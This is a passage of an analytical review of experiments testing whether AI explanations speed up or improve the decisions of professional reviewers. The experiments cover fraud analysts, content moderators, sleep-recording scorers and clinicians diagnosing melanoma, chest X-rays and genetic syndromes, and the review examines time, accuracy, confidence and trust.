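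Suppose an analyst reviews ten payments of $100, nine genuine and one fraudulent. The possible revenue is 4 × $900 = $3,600. A single mistake leaves the analyst's accuracy at 90%, but declining a genuine payment loses the merchant $80, or 2.2% of the possible revenue, while approving the fraudulent one loses $300, or 8.3%.

The mean times in the table's first column include the ten minutes added for every payment passed to a senior. The third column subtracts those minutes, using the published share of payments passed on, to estimate how long the analysts themselves took.

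| | Mean time | Passed to a senior | Analyst's own time | Money lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 79.2 s | 5.9% | 44 s | 9.5% |
| Score | 51.3 s | 2.2% | 38 s | 8.9% |
| Score and TreeSHAP | 67.3 s | 3.2% | 48 s | 9.7% |
| Score and TreeInterpreter | 65.6 s | 2.8% | 49 s | 10.0% |
| Score and LIME | 57.7 s | 2.6% | 42 s | 11.6% |
| Score and random inputs | 56.3 s | 1.2% | 49 s | 9.0% |
| Score and irrelevant inputs | 62.2 s | 1.6% | 53 s | 9.7% |

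TreeSHAP is a fast way of calculating SHAP values for models built from decision trees, and the first experiment used it too.

### Where the seconds went

The score alone saved analysts 27.9 seconds per payment compared with unaided work. Adding an explanation slowed them by 16.0 seconds with TreeSHAP, 14.3 with TreeInterpreter and 6.4 with LIME. Analysts who saw the score and a TreeSHAP explanation were therefore still 11.9 seconds faster than when unaided. The TreeSHAP and TreeInterpreter slowdowns were statistically significant (p = 0.01 and 0.03), but LIME's was not. Because three methods were tested, those p-values are only modest evidence of a slowdown. The evidence that the score saved time is much stronger (p = 0.0001).

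Most of the time saved by the score came from analysts passing on fewer payments. They passed on about 30 of the 500 with only the data and 11 with the score. At ten minutes each, that difference accounts for 22 of the 28 seconds saved. The analysts' own work on a payment became only about 6 seconds shorter. With the TreeSHAP explanation, they passed on about 16 payments, five more than with the score alone. Those five account for 6 of the 16 seconds that the explanation added, and the analysts' own work accounts for the other 10.

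Without the ten minutes added for senior review, analysts took about 44 seconds unaided, 38 with the score, and 48 with the score and a TreeSHAP explanation. They were no faster with the explanation than unaided and may have been slower, although a 4-second gap could easily be due to chance. On these figures, adding TreeSHAP to the score saves time overall compared with unaided work only if the senior analyst's review takes more than about two and a half minutes. The score alone is faster than the score with TreeSHAP however long the review takes.

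The slower decisions did not reduce losses, which were slightly higher with all three explanation methods than with the score alone, though none of the differences was statistically significant. Martin, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations*, analysed the same decisions and estimated 90% intervals for the loss of 6.8% to 11.2% with the score alone and 7.8% to 11.6% with TreeSHAP. These intervals are wide enough that an explanation could save or cost the merchant a couple of percentage points. Explanations might therefore have a small benefit, but the merchant would have to weigh it against the slowdown that the experiment detected.

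The accuracy results from the first experiment weren't replicated either. At the true fraud rate, the score raised accuracy from 76.6% to 82.2% (p = 0.03), and adding explanations left it between 80.9% and 83.2%. Accuracy rose with the score because analysts declined fewer genuine payments. They caught about 49% of frauds with or without the score, and since a missed fraud costs the merchant much more than a declined sale, the money lost hardly changed.

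### Lists of random and irrelevant inputs

If the real explanations had slowed analysts down by giving them something worth thinking about, lists of random or irrelevant inputs should have taken less time. Analysts were 11 seconds faster with random inputs than with TreeSHAP (p = 0.08), but they also passed on fewer payments, about 6 compared with 16, which is enough to account for the whole gap. Their own time per payment was almost the same, at 49 and 48 seconds. They took longest with irrelevant inputs, at about 53 seconds.

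The random and irrelevant lists added at least as much time as the real ones, so a list of six inputs probably takes an analyst roughly ten seconds whatever is in it. LIME is the exception, adding only about 4 seconds. Amarasinghe and colleagues point out that analysts saw TreeSHAP first and the random and irrelevant lists last, so they may have learned by then to ignore lists that didn't help. That might explain why the analysts passed on fewer payments, but it doesn't fit well with the added time, since an ignored list should take almost none.

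The content of the explanations didn't improve decisions either. Analysts lost 9.0% of the possible revenue with random inputs and 9.7% with irrelevant ones, compared with 9.7% to 11.6% with real explanations.

Martin and colleagues tested whether the explanations contained useful information that the analysts failed to use by replacing the analysts with machine-learning models. They trained each model on 1,000 payments to predict fraud from the payment data, the score and one kind of explanation, then tested it on 500 more. The models with explanations lost between 7.1% and 10.3% of the possible revenue, depending on the method, while a model without them lost 9.7%. The differences were not statistically significant, so the explanations gave no clear benefit even to a program that used every number on the screen. Guo and colleagues' proof would lead one to expect this when the reader already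 has the data and the score. The samples were small, though, and a larger test might find a slight gain.

### Practice, three analysts and uncertain cases

Because both experiments ran in a fixed order, practice could explain part of the time the score appeared to save. In the second experiment, getting only 6 seconds faster through practice would explain the whole reduction in the analysts' own time. The drop in payments passed on is harder to explain by practice, but analysts may have become more willing to decide as the experiment went on. They approved 72% of payments in the first condition, 81% in the second and 86% in the random and irrelevant conditions at the end.

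Practice can't explain why they then slowed down, but two other effects of the order might. Analysts could have been slow at first because the explanations were new to them, but their times should then have fallen as they got used to the lists, and the last two explanation conditions were no faster than the first. Tiredness is harder to exclude, because the study didn't end with another batch of score-only payments to check for it. However, the slowdown already appeared in the TreeSHAP condition, directly after the score-only condition, and tiredness would probably have set in more gradually.

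With only three analysts, one person's habits could also have distorted the averages. Amarasinghe and colleagues therefore estimated the effects again with a regression, a statistical model that allowed for differences between the analysts and in the value of the payments. The score still saved 27.9 seconds, TreeSHAP added 15.9 seconds and TreeInterpreter added 14.2. One unusually slow analyst is therefore unlikely to have produced the result, but other analysts might respond differently. The second experiment is not an independent replication of the first, because the same three people took part in both.

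LIME was the slowest of the three explanation methods in the first experiment and the fastest in the second, while TreeInterpreter went from clearly the fastest to nearly the slowest. These times therefore don't give a merchant a good reason to choose one method over another.

Finally, nearly all the payments came from the range in which the model is unsure. Inputs in that range tend to be mixed, with some suggesting fraud and others suggesting a genuine payment, so an analyst may be just as unsure after reading the list. Analysts might handle a payment much faster if it had a strong score and the reasons all pointed the same way. This limitation hardly matters for this merchant, because its analysts never see the clear cases, but it matters more for a team that reviews every case.

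### The analysts' own views, and their confidence

In interviews after the second experiment, the analysts made two main suggestions. They wanted more context for the listed inputs, such as how those inputs had related to past decisions, so that they could learn over time when to trust them. They also wanted the system to use the explanations to rearrange the page so that relevant details were easier to find, because in the experiment the explanations were an extra thing to read. They added that they normally get feedback on their performance, which they did not get in the experiment.

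Martin and colleagues used their trained models to test a more drastic version of the second idea, in which the analyst would see the score and the six listed inputs but not the rest of the payment's data. Hiding the rest raised the loss only from 7.1% to 7.2% with TreeInterpreter and from 8.1% to 9.7% with TreeSHAP, but from 10.3% to 15.2% with LIME. No analyst has tried working this way, and they might not like it. When asked which inputs mattered for different kinds of payment, the analysts treated all inputs as about equally important for a genuine one. To approve a payment, they apparently want to see that nothing is wrong anywhere, and a list of six inputs can't show them that. Since about 85% of the payments they review are genuine, this could limit the time that any short list saves.

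In the first experiment, Jesus and colleagues asked analysts only about the explanations, including whether each one had helped them decide faster, and didn't measure self-confidence. LIME did worst on the question about speed, perhaps because its lists were repetitive. One input appeared in 90% of them, while TreeInterpreter's most common input appeared in 45% of its lists.

In the second experiment, analysts gave the top confidence rating, "I'm sure", to 12% of their decisions with the data only and 24% with the score. Adding real explanations to the score raised that share by more than another 10 percentage points (p < 0.001). Random and irrelevant explanations left confidence at about the level of the score alone. Those two conditions came last, so analysts growing surer over time can't alone explain the rise. The content of the explanations seems to have affected how sure analysts felt,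 but it had no visible effect on how long they took or how well they decided.

Ratings from 1 to 5 can't establish whether the extra confidence was overconfidence. Accuracy was a little over 80% with the score alone and stayed there with explanations, so analysts who were sure of only a quarter of their decisions may have been too cautious to begin with. The researchers also detected no practical effect of the extra confidence, since analysts with explanations passed on no fewer payments than analysts with the score alone.

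### Other professional reviewers

Evidence about time from other reviewing jobs is mostly similar, though none of it comes from an experiment with all three conditions. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at the Singapore bank OCBC that flags accounts criminals may be using to move stolen money. Analysts there found raw SHAP charts time-consuming and preferred written summaries, but the researchers collected only their opinions and did not compare times.

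In *Fool Me Once?* (2024), an experiment on clinical decision support, participants took 36.0 seconds per case when the AI gave no explanation and 43.1 seconds when it gave both a written and a visual one. Their time did not differ significantly between correct and incorrect explanations, much as the fraud analysts took as long with random lists as with real ones.

How long people take with an explanation also seems to depend on its form. In *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2026), 24 people sorted simulated computer-security alerts. They took 18.4 seconds per alert when the AI showed how confident it was, 16.7 when it gave two or three sentences of reasons, and 21.2 when it described what would have changed its recommendation. This is weak evidence for professional work, since half the participants were students and each person saw only four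 alerts in each condition.

The clearest contrary result comes from *Explainability and Hate Speech* (Calabrese, Neves and colleagues, 2024), which asked 25 professional moderators at Snapchat to judge whether posts broke hate speech rules. Each moderator judged 800 posts with no help, 800 with the text of the rule the post had supposedly broken, and 800 with coloured tags on the post marking, for example, the group under attack and the words that dehumanised it. The order varied randomly between moderators.

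The text of the rule made no difference to speed (0.02 seconds, give or take 0.32). Moderators already knew the rules, and 92% said they looked at the text only when in doubt or not at all. The tags saved 1.34 seconds per post, or 7.4%, with no measurable loss of accuracy. Over 800 posts, that is about 18 minutes out of four hours. Nine moderators became significantly faster with the tags, thirteen showed no clear change and three became slower. All three who slowed down had seen the tagged posts first, when the material was still unfamiliar, so practice affected individual results here too. Because the order varied, the practice effect should largely cancel out in the average.

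This experiment had far more professionals than the fraud experiments and a better design for measuring time, so it is good evidence that explanations can speed up skilled reviewers. The tags may have helped because, unlike the red and green lists, they sit on words the moderator has to read anyway. But people wrote the explanations, and the researchers edited them by hand and made sure that 80% of the posts had correct ones. The best published model for producing such tags scored only 53% on a standard accuracy measure at the time, and Calabrese and colleagues left it out because wrong tags would have hidden the effect of right ones.

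## Did a transparent AI speed up the scoring of sleep recordings?

The Snapchat moderators saw explanations that people had written and corrected by hand. Kraft, Theissler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*, tested explanations generated by the AI, again with professionals doing slow review work. Sessions took about twice as long with transparent assistance as with opaque assistance. It is much harder to tell whether either kind of assistance was faster than working unaided, because the researchers did not time manual scoring separately.

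The task was to mark arousals, brief disturbances in a sleeping person's brain activity. Sleep laboratories record brain waves, eye movements, muscle tension, breathing and pulse through the night. A scorer then looks through the traces and marks where each arousal starts. Doctors use the number of arousals per hour of sleep when they diagnose disorders such as sleep apnoea.

Eight professional scorers took part, all with at least four years' experience in sleep diagnostics. The AI was a neural network trained on recordings scored at a hospital in Esslingen, Germany. It highlighted stretches in which an arousal probably began, and scorers could accept, move or ignore its suggestions, or add their own marks. Kraft and colleagues had tuned the network to miss as few arousals as possible, so it also raised many false alarms.

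Each scorer scored about the first three hours of sleep for four patients. For two patients, they had the AI from the start, using an opaque version for one and a transparent version for the other. For the other two, they scored the recording by hand and then reviewed it with the AI's suggestions, again using a different version for each patient. The order of the four sessions varied randomly between scorers, so practice is less of a concern here than in the fraud experiments.

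### What the transparent version showed

The network gives every moment of the night a confidence score for the start of an arousal. The transparent version drew this score as a trace beside the patient's signals, along with the threshold the score had to pass before the AI made a suggestion. It also marked the most likely starting point and showed the highest confidence score within each suggestion as a small bar.

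Kraft and colleagues generated the reasons with DeepLIFT, using random noise as the reference input. For each suggestion, scorers could open a chart showing the surrounding 60 seconds of the ten signals that had contributed most, in order of importance. Dots on each signal marked the moments that had raised the score most, and the researchers left out anything that had lowered it. Scorers could choose between three levels of detail. A separate bar chart ranked the signals by their importance across all suggestions.

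Abdominal movement, pulse and chest movement topped that ranking, but under the official scoring rules an arousal has to be visible in the brain waves. One scorer said the AI used very different data from what a person would normally look at, and another wanted it to put brain waves first. A chart that highlights the pulse may explain the AI's suggestion, but the scorer still has to inspect the brain waves before accepting it.

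All eight scorers called the explanations completely understandable, but that doesn't show that the explanations accurately reflect how the network reached its suggestions. When Kraft and colleagues analysed one suggestion with a second method, GradientSHAP, the two methods agreed only weakly about which moments had mattered for most signals.

### Session times

When the AI was available from the start, the median session took 18 minutes with opaque assistance and 36 with transparent assistance. When scorers used the AI as a later check, the median was 38 minutes with opaque assistance and 66 with transparent assistance. These longer times include the manual scoring that came first, and Kraft and colleagues do not say how long that took.

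If the two recordings were about equally demanding, transparent assistance from the start saved a typical scorer a couple of minutes at most, and may well have taken longer than manual scoring. It took 36 minutes. The median for manual scoring plus the opaque check was about 38 minutes, so the median for manual scoring alone must have been lower than that. Opaque assistance from the start took 18 minutes and probably saved time, unless the opaque check took up more than half of the 38 minutes.

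The totals may also understate how much the explanations slowed the check. If manual scoring took 25 minutes in both check sessions (an invented figure), the opaque check took 13 minutes and the transparent check 41, about three times as long.

Scorers would probably lose less time than this in ordinary work. The study's instructions required them to engage with the explanations, and a moderator watched their screens. Busy scorers working unsupervised might skip many of the charts. The scorers were also new to the system, and the researchers noticed them speeding up after the first few explanations. Some took about as long with transparent assistance as with opaque assistance. *A Clinical Decision Support System for Sleep Staging Tasks* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2022) tested a different AI with explanations on nine sleep technicians, one of whom was used to working fast and so ignored the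 explanations.

A more basic problem is that each kind of session used a different recording, which was the same for all eight scorers. A harder recording would therefore make that kind of assistance look slower, and recruiting more scorers would not help. The number of suggestions probably didn't slow the transparent sessions, because the AI made fewer on their recordings. Over the whole night, it made 254 suggestions on the recording scored with transparent assistance from the start and 263 on its opaque counterpart. For the check sessions, the figures were 331 and 391. However, scorers only covered each recording up to 1 a.m., and the balance may have been different in those hours.

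Kraft and colleagues ran no statistical test on the times. A doubling under both arrangements is unlikely to be due to chance, but the exact factor could easily be wrong.

### Felt speed

One scorer wrote that the evaluation "went much faster" with the transparent AI than with manual scoring, because the AI could be relied on to have marked everything important. The recorded times can't confirm or refute this. They show only how the scorer's speed differed between transparent and opaque assistance: this person was 1.5 times faster with transparent assistance when the AI was there from the start, but took about twice as long with it in the check sessions.

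As a group, the scorers also found the system with explanations easier to work with, although it was slower. They rated the ease of checking the AI's suggestions at 8.8 out of 10 with explanations and 7.8 without, and all eight said the explanations had helped them check. Checking may simply feel easier when there is something to look at, even if it takes longer. Hospitals that ask their staff whether explanations save time could therefore get the wrong answer.

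In the shortest session, which lasted five minutes, a scorer using the opaque AI looked only at its suggestions and skipped everything in between.

### Sleep scoring with and without advice

In another study, *World of ScoreCraft*, Holm, Óskarsson and colleagues (2025) timed technologists doing sleep staging, which means assigning each 30 seconds of a recording to a stage such as dreaming or deep sleep. Sixteen technologists scored the same hour of sleep with and without recommendations, at least a week apart. The recommendations covered half of the 30-second pieces and came without explanations. All of them came from a human scorer, but the researchers labelled half as AI-generated and deliberately made some of them wrong.

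The recommendations made the technologists slightly slower. Their average time per piece rose from 1.9 to 2.0 seconds on standard laboratory recordings and from 2.0 to 2.1 seconds on recordings from equipment that patients fit themselves. For an eight-hour recording, the extra tenth of a second per piece adds up to about a minute and a half.

Holm and colleagues nevertheless suggest that recommendations could save 17 minutes on a night that takes two hours to score. They base that estimate on technologists being 0.3 seconds faster with correct recommendations than with incorrect ones. Compared with no recommendation, correct ones saved only 0.1 seconds on the standard recordings and added 0.1 seconds on the others. About a third of the recommendations on the standard recordings differed from the technologists' majority view, so a better AI might save more time.

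A small trial of a real AI was more encouraging. In *An optimized framework for processing multicentric polysomnographic data incorporating expert human oversight* (2024), technologists scored ten recordings with and without an AI system called aSAGA-UA. One averaged about 30 minutes per recording alone and 21 with the AI, and another averaged 37 alone and 26 with it. Both saved about 30%, but these are only two people, and they may have been faster the second time they scored a recording because they had already seen it.

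This evidence can't replace the data missing from Kraft and colleagues' study, because the tasks and systems differ. But it suggests that even unexplained advice may not save a sleep scorer time.

### Accuracy by two standards

Experts disagree a great deal about arousals, so Kraft and colleagues judged accuracy against two standards. The first was the hospital's own scoring, in which one expert had marked each recording. The second was a consensus they built from the manual marks of the eight scorers and the hospital's expert.

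To form the consensus, they grouped marks that were close together in time. They then estimated how likely each group was to be a real arousal, given how reliable each scorer seemed, and used those estimates to re-estimate each scorer's reliability. They repeated these two steps until the estimates stabilized.

The measure of accuracy was F1, which penalises both missed arousals and false marks:

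F1 = 2 × found / (2 × found + false marks + missed).

On the two recordings that scorers had also marked by hand, the hospital's expert had marked 160 arousals. The AI found 130 of these, missed 30 and made 80 false marks, so its F1 score, which can range from 0 to 1, was 260 / (260 + 80 + 30) = 0.70.

| | Hospital's standard (160 arousals): found / false marks | F1 | Consensus (76 arousals): found / false marks | F1 |
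|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scorers unaided | 58 / 50 | 0.42 | 51 / 56 | 0.57 |
| Scorers with AI | 88 / 66 | 0.56 | 64 / 90 | 0.57 |
| AI alone | 130 / 80 | 0.70 | 73 / 137 | 0.51 |

The first two rows are averages over the eight scorers, and the second combines opaque and transparent assistance. All eight scorers improved with the AI when judged by the hospital's standard (p = 0.012), though on average they still did worse than the AI alone. They showed no measurable gain when judged by the consensus. Scorers found more arousals with the AI, but they also made more false marks, which cancelled the benefit.

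The comparison with the hospital's scoring favours the AI, which had learned from that scoring, while the comparison with the consensus favours unaided work, because the scorers' own manual marks helped to form the consensus. The safest reading is that the AI moved scorers towards the habits of one hospital. This could still be useful to a laboratory that wants its staff to score alike, and the standard deviation of scorers' F1 values did fall from 0.09 to 0.05.

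In the same six hours of recording, the hospital's expert marked more than twice as many arousals as the consensus contains. Agreement between the scorers was only 0.11, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Other groups have agreed much more closely, such as the three raters in *Analysis of Interrater Reliability and Interpretive Discrepancies in Polysomnography Scoring* (2026), who reached 0.87 for arousals. Part of the difference probably comes from the calculation, since Kraft and colleagues counted only the groups of marks and left out the long quiet stretches on which everyone agreed. But arousals do seem hard to score consistently. In *Feasibility and acceptance of self-applied home type-II PSG studies* (2025), two certified scorers had an agreement of 0.62 on the rate of arousals and 0.97 on the rate of breathing disturbances.

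### The 30% advantage for explanations

Kraft and colleagues' main claim for explanations is that, in the check sessions, scorers performed about 30% better with transparent AI than with opaque AI. Performance here is the F1 of the scorer with the AI divided by the F1 of the AI alone, both measured against the hospital's standard. The dissertation that includes the study, *Explainable AI for Clinical Decision Support* (2026), also reports advantages for transparent over opaque AI.

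| | AI alone | Scorers with AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the start, opaque | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| From the start, transparent | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.84 |
| As a later check, opaque | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.69 |
| As a later check, transparent | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.90 |

The researchers picked recordings on which the AI did about equally well over the whole night, with F1 between 0.72 and 0.77. But in the hours that the scorers covered, it did clearly worse on both recordings they saw with transparent assistance. Kraft and colleagues used the ratio to allow for this, since people are likely to do worse with help from a worse AI. Scorers also rely on their own skill, though, especially when they have already marked the recording by hand, so dividing by the AI's score can overcorrect.

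Scorers who reached an F1 of 0.55 in both check sessions would have a ratio of 0.73 in the opaque session and 0.83 in the transparent one, a 14% improvement even though their F1 was the same. Roughly half of the reported 30% could come from this. The other half is the difference between F1 scores of 0.52 and 0.59, which come from two different patients. When the AI was available from the start, scorers had a lower F1 with explanations than without, and the difference in the ratio was not statistically significant.

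Copying the AI also produces a high ratio, since a scorer who accepted every suggestion and added nothing would get a ratio of 1. Kraft and colleagues warn that a high ratio may reflect trust or compliance, and they found that scorers generally added more marks after seeing explained suggestions than unexplained ones.

A fairer test compares each scorer's result with their own manual scoring of the same recording. Kraft and colleagues did this for the total number of arousals, which matters more to doctors than the exact position of each mark. The average error in the total fell from 35 arousals to 21 after the transparent check, and from 31 to 27 after the opaque one. The larger drop after the transparent check suggests that explanations may help, but neither drop was statistically significant.

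Hwang and colleagues avoided the problem of unequal recordings by having technicians stage the same stretches of sleep twice, once with the AI's predictions alone and once with explanations too. The average F1, on a scale of 0 to 100, was 60.2 without explanations and 61.3 with them (p = 0.09). Technicians with less than five years' experience gained more, from 56.8 to 60.6, but there were only four of them. On a separate set of stretches, technicians scored 43.2 unaided and 68.0 with both predictions and explanations. Most of the benefit therefore seems to have come from the predictions rather than the explanations. Hwang and colleagues did not measure how long the staging took.

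### Trust ratings and calibration

The scorers in Kraft and colleagues' study rated their confidence in their manual scoring at 8.4 out of 10. They rated their trust in the AI at 7.3 with opaque assistance and 8.8 with transparent assistance. They found the transparent version more useful and enjoyable, and seven of the eight said they would use the system as it was or with minor changes.

Scorers reported more trust when the suggestions came with explanations, even though the same network made the suggestions in both versions and did worse on the recordings with explanations. The ratings are therefore not evidence that explanations gave scorers the right amount of trust. Explanations could justify some extra trust in the system as a whole if they helped people catch the network's mistakes, but a higher rating can't show that they did.

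The scorer who praised the AI most may have trusted it too much. They wrote "95% correctly marked" and said that no other sleep system could match it. If they meant that the AI found 95% of arousals, they were about right by the consensus, since it found 73 of 76. But the question was about false alarms, and only 62% of the AI's suggestions were right by the hospital's standard and 35% by the consensus. With the AI's help, this scorer's false marks rose from 156 to 236 by the consensus, and their F1 of 0.39 was the lowest in the group. Kraft and colleagues call this misplaced trust. The scorer's assisted F1 was average by the hospital's standard, however, so whether the trust was misplaced depends partly on which standard is correct.

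Even if everyone agreed on the right answers, a single trust rating couldn't measure calibration, because it doesn't show whether the scorer trusted the AI more when it was right than when it was wrong.

The scoring software let people rate their confidence in each mark on five levels, from "very uncertain" to "fully confident", with "confident" as the default. Kraft and colleagues do not report how these ratings compared with accuracy. The ratings would also cover only the arousals that a scorer had marked, and unaided scorers missed 102 of 160 by the hospital's standard.

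Hwang and colleagues came closer to testing whether trust in the AI was deserved, by including stretches of recording that it had staged wrongly. In interviews, technicians said the explanations made the AI more convincing when it disagreed with them. But they detected no more of its mistakes with explanations than without (p = 0.39), and were no better at correcting those they detected.

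## What happens to doctors' confidence and reading time when the AI explains itself?

The sleep scorers rated how much they trusted the AI, not how sure they were of their own marks. Researchers in other branches of medicine have asked doctors how sure they are of their diagnoses, and the results suggest that explanations make them slightly surer, if at all. The effect on reading time is harder to establish because few researchers have measured it.

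Two of the main experiments concern melanoma. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024) measured clinicians' confidence, and a follow-up, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025), tracked dermatologists' eye movements. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) tested physicians on chest X-rays. *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool* (Sümer, Huber and colleagues, 2025) tested geneticists on recognising syndromes from photographs of faces, and *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan, 2025) used breast ultrasound images.

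| Task | Conditions | Who took part | Self-confidence | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma, 2024 | All three, in a fixed order | 116 clinicians, nearly all dermatologists | Yes | No comparison |
| Melanoma, 2025 | Opaque, then transparent | 76 dermatologists | No | Eye movements only |
| Chest X-rays | Opaque and transparent | 222 radiologists and other physicians | Yes | No |
| Faces | All three, with explanations for one random group | 31 medical geneticists | Yes | No |
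| Breast ultrasound | All three, in a fixed order | 28 clinicians in breast cancer care | No | Yes, but not by type of explanation |

All five studies included AI assistance both with and without explanations, so in principle they can isolate the effect of the explanations, unlike the experiment with anaesthetists that Amarasinghe and colleagues criticised.

### Three looks at the same moles

In the first melanoma experiment, each clinician judged 15 magnified photographs of skin, one of them a hidden repeat. Half of the 14 different lesions were melanomas and half were harmless moles. The clinicians first worked unaided. At least two weeks later they saw the same photographs in the same order with the AI's diagnosis, and at least two weeks after that they saw them with the diagnosis and its reasons. The researchers didn't tell them that the photographs were the same.

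Chanda and colleagues built the AI around features that dermatologists already use, such as grey patterns or black dots near the edge of a lesion. It diagnosed melanoma if it found at least two features typical of melanoma. Its explanation named the features, outlined them on the photograph and graded the evidence for each as strong or weaker.

The researchers published average confidence and trust separately for cases in which the AI was certain and uncertain. The table combines them.

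| | Unaided | Diagnosis only | Diagnosis and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 66.2% | 72.3% | 73.2% |
| Confidence in own diagnosis (1 to 10) | – | 7.52 | 7.78 |
| Trust in the AI (1 to 10) | – | 6.72 | 6.95 |

The AI's diagnosis alone raised clinicians' balanced accuracy by about 6 points, or nearly one more lesion diagnosed correctly per clinician. Adding the AI's reasons raised it by another 0.9 points, or about one more correct diagnosis for every eight clinicians, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.34). Even with the reasons, the clinicians did worse than the AI, which scored 81% on the test images.

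The AI's reasons raised doctors' average confidence rating by only 0.26 points, or 3.5%. Chanda and colleagues report a larger rise of 12.25% (9.06% to 15.74%), most likely because they averaged the percentage changes for individual photographs, which exaggerates rises. If a doctor's rating goes from 4 to 8 on one photograph and from 8 to 4 on another, the changes of +100% and −50% average +25%, although the doctor is no surer overall. Similarly, the average trust rating rose by 3.5%, compared with the reported 17.5%.

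The small remaining rise in confidence may not all come from the explanations. By the last phase, the clinicians were judging these lesions for the third time and had already worked with the AI once. Even if they didn't recognise the photographs, they may have become more comfortable with the task. The experiment had no group that saw the AI's diagnosis twice without explanations, so we can't tell how much confidence rises with repetition alone.

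The last phase also introduced the grades of evidence, which showed clinicians how certain the AI was. Clinicians were 0.13 points more confident in their diagnosis when the AI had strong evidence than when it did not (p = 0.039). But the gap had already been 0.07 points in the previous phase, when they could not see the grades, so seeing them barely affected confidence. Clinicians' trust in the AI was the same whether or not it was certain.

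Trust did depend a little on whether the AI's reasons matched the clinician's own. In the unaided phase, the clinicians had picked out the features behind each of their diagnoses, which let the researchers measure the overlap as

overlap = 2 × features in both lists / (features in the clinician's list + features in the AI's list).

If the clinician and the AI each list two features and share one, the overlap is 0.5. When both diagnosed melanoma, more overlap was associated with more trust (correlation 0.23). When both diagnosed a mole, the correlation was slightly negative (−0.10), perhaps because the AI's most common reason was that the mole was a "melanoma simulator", a label many clinicians disagreed with.

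When the AI gives a reason the doctor has already thought of, it adds no new information about the lesion, so it could make the doctor more confident without making them more accurate. This would fit the results, but the researchers tested whether overlap between the doctor's and the AI's reasons was linked to trust, not whether it was linked to self-confidence.

### Does accuracy rise as well?

The eye-tracking study did find a gain in accuracy. Its 76 dermatologists judged 16 photographs with the AI's diagnosis and, at least two weeks later, judged them again with the AI's reasons as well. Balanced accuracy rose from 79.9% to 82.7% (p = 0.013), which is a little under half an extra lesion judged correctly per dermatologist. The researchers did not ask the dermatologists how confident they were, so the study can't show whether confidence rose with accuracy.

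Chanda and colleagues suggest several reasons why this gain was larger than the earlier one. The new AI was more accurate, it showed only its most confident explanation instead of all of them, and the dermatologists did not have to rate their confidence and trust as they worked. These reasons are plausible, but the gains of 0.9 and 2.8 points are close enough that the difference could be due to chance. Practice may also have had an effect, because the order was fixed.

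*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reports a result much like that of the first melanoma experiment. In the study, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans under all three conditions in sequence. They were right 82.5% of the time unaided, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% with a heatmap as well. The gain from adding the heatmap was not statistically significant, and 31% of the changes the neurosurgeons made after seeing the heatmaps were wrong.

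Results are also mixed across a wider set of medical studies. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (2026) found 13 studies of how explanations affect performance. Performance improved in five, did not change in six and got worse in two. This count ignores the size of each study, so it is weak evidence of the average effect, but it is consistent with Haag's finding that the average benefit is small.

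Ud Din and colleagues' own count looks more favourable. They reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians assessed explanations of medical images. Of the 34 that measured effects on decisions, they classed 23 as positive. However, they accepted either AI without explanations or no AI at all as the baseline, so their count doesn't separate the effect of the explanations from the effect of the advice. For example, they classed the study of neurosurgeons as positive, even though nearly all of the improvement came from the prediction.

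### Correct advice on chest X-rays

Gaube and colleagues gave physicians a series of chest X-rays, each with a short patient history and a suggested diagnosis. Some X-rays also had a mark showing where the abnormality was. All the advice was correct, and the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI and the rest from an experienced radiologist.

The marks changed average confidence by no more than 0.10 points on a scale from 1 to 7. Using a statistical model covering all the physicians, Gaube and colleagues estimated the effect at 0.06 points (−0.09 to 0.20). This estimate is compatible with the first melanoma experiment, where confidence rose by 0.26 points on a scale from 1 to 10. That rise and the top of Gaube and colleagues' range each cover about 3% of their scales.

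The label affected some physicians' confidence more than the marks did. Radiologists were 0.32 points more confident in their diagnosis when the advice was labeled as coming from an AI rather than a human (p < 0.0001), although the label contained no information about the patient. The label hardly changed other physicians' confidence.

The marks did make physicians more accurate, by 5.7% among specialists in internal and emergency medicine (p = 0.042) and by a less certain 3.4% among radiologists (p = 0.12). This is roughly the reverse of the first melanoma experiment, in which confidence rose and accuracy did not measurably change. But the advice was always right, so anything that persuaded physicians to follow it would have made them more accurate, and the gain doesn't show how the marks would work with an AI that makes mistakes. A mark on an X-ray also helps people find the abnormality,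 much as the heatmaps helped factory workers find missing components.

### Genetic syndromes and faces

Sümer and colleagues avoided the problem of a fixed order by assigning geneticists to groups at random. The geneticists looked at 18 photographs of children. For each one, they chose one of five syndromes or "unaffected" on their own and rated their confidence on a five-point scale, then saw the AI's output and did both again. Eighteen geneticists saw only the AI's probabilities for each answer. The other 13 also saw a heatmap of the face and a chart of how much the eyes, nose and mouth had contributed. The researchers chose the photographs so that the AI was right on two-thirds of them.

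| Change after seeing the AI | Probabilities only | Probabilities and reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all faces | +5.6 points | +3.1 points |
| Accuracy when the AI was right | +19.0 points | +14.6 points |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong | −21.3 points | −20.5 points |
| Confidence when the AI was right | +0.30 | +0.41 |
| Confidence when the AI was wrong | −0.06 | −0.15 |

Over all 18 faces, the geneticists' confidence rose by about 0.18 points when they saw the AI's probabilities and 0.22 when they also saw its reasons, so the reasons hardly affected average confidence. But with reasons, confidence rose more when the AI was right and fell more when it was wrong, as it should with a good explanation. This difference may well be chance, because the groups were small and the results varied widely within them. Sümer and colleagues say that confirming it would take more participants.

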